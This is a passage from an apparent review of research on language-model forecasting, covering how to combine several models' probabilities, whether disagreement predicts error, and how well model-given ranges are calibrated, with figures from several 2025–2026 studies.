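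Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it from the best combination lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the other could replace it. The researchers chose and scored the best combination on the same questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

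Averaging can also do worse than always saying 50%. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, without news search, about 94 events decided after their training data ended. The average of their probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313, while always saying 50% scores 0.25 (Douven counts the squared error once for yes-or-no events). Weights learned from earlier questions improved the score to 0.241, only slightly better than 0.25. The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the others', and had almost no relation to accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a high probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Douven warns that a wide spread of forecasts is not the same as independent errors.

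Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had more success with learned weights. They compared 70 language-model forecasters in 16 overlapping groups, each made up of forecasters that had answered the same questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one. Some of these results may be luck, because each group had about 70 pairs on average. Adding more models did not reliably help.

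Averaging repeated forecasts from one system can also improve accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the average of several runs was far more accurate than a single run, and that using the median instead made little difference.

### Does the spread predict forecast error?

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, repeated the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters with GPT-4o, giving it 2,368 different descriptions of economists to imitate. For inflation in the following year, the standard deviation of the model's forecasts was typically 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the human panel. But between 2013 and 2023 the model's median forecast missed by 0.95 points, almost as much as the human median, which missed by 1.00. The model's error was more than twenty times its spread, even though its training data may have included many of the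 outcomes. Removing the descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy, so using 2,368 of them was in effect asking one forecaster the same question repeatedly.

Even when a wider spread goes with larger errors, it may add no new information. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, studied 928 price forecasts for shares and other assets by seven AI "advisors", all versions of Gemini with different instructions. The table compares the forecasts on which the advisors agreed most and least.

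| Average error, percentage points | Advisors' average forecast | Forecast of no price change |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the least disagreement | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Quarter with the most disagreement | 21.1 | 21.2 |

The advisors' errors doubled, but so did the errors of a forecast that ignored their advice. The advisors disagreed mostly about assets whose prices had recently been volatile, which are hard for anyone to predict. The quarter of forecasts with the least volatile past prices had an average error of 8.0 points, lower than the quarter with the most agreement, although this advantage almost disappeared when Ramdowar left out one of the four periods. The advisors' agreement showed which assets were easier to forecast, but not where their advice was better than no advice.

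### Asking for a range

A language model can also give a range, as the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey did. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions about events after their training data ended, and let them search older news articles. The ranges contained the truth from 61.5% of the time (DeepSeek v3.2) to 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). If errors are roughly normal, the ranges needed to be 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide to reach 90%. That shortfall is large but much smaller than the gap between spread and error in the GPT-4o survey, though the questions and models differed.

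Every model also tended to give wider ranges on questions where its error was larger. The ranges were least reliable for very large quantities. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time, but when it was above 100,000, most models' ranges contained it less than 65% of the time. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

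Asking a model for ranges at a higher confidence level doesn't fix the problem. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested rough numerical estimates and found that as the requested confidence rose, the share of ranges containing the truth often levelled off well below the target. Adjusting the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set their width, brought that share to the target.

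In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to turn another model's stated probability for a yes-or-no event into a distribution over possible probabilities. They trained it on past outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities with the means of these distributions improved its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. A simple recalibration of the stated probabilities reached 0.129, so most of the gain came from correcting overconfidence.

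The width of the distribution predicted error more consistently than the other signals Dai and colleagues tried. The spread across one model's samples helped somewhat but distinguished poorly among the most uncertain forecasts, and the models' stated confidence was mostly noise. But the small model learned the width partly from disagreement between people, so the distribution may be too narrow on questions where human forecasters all make the same mistake.
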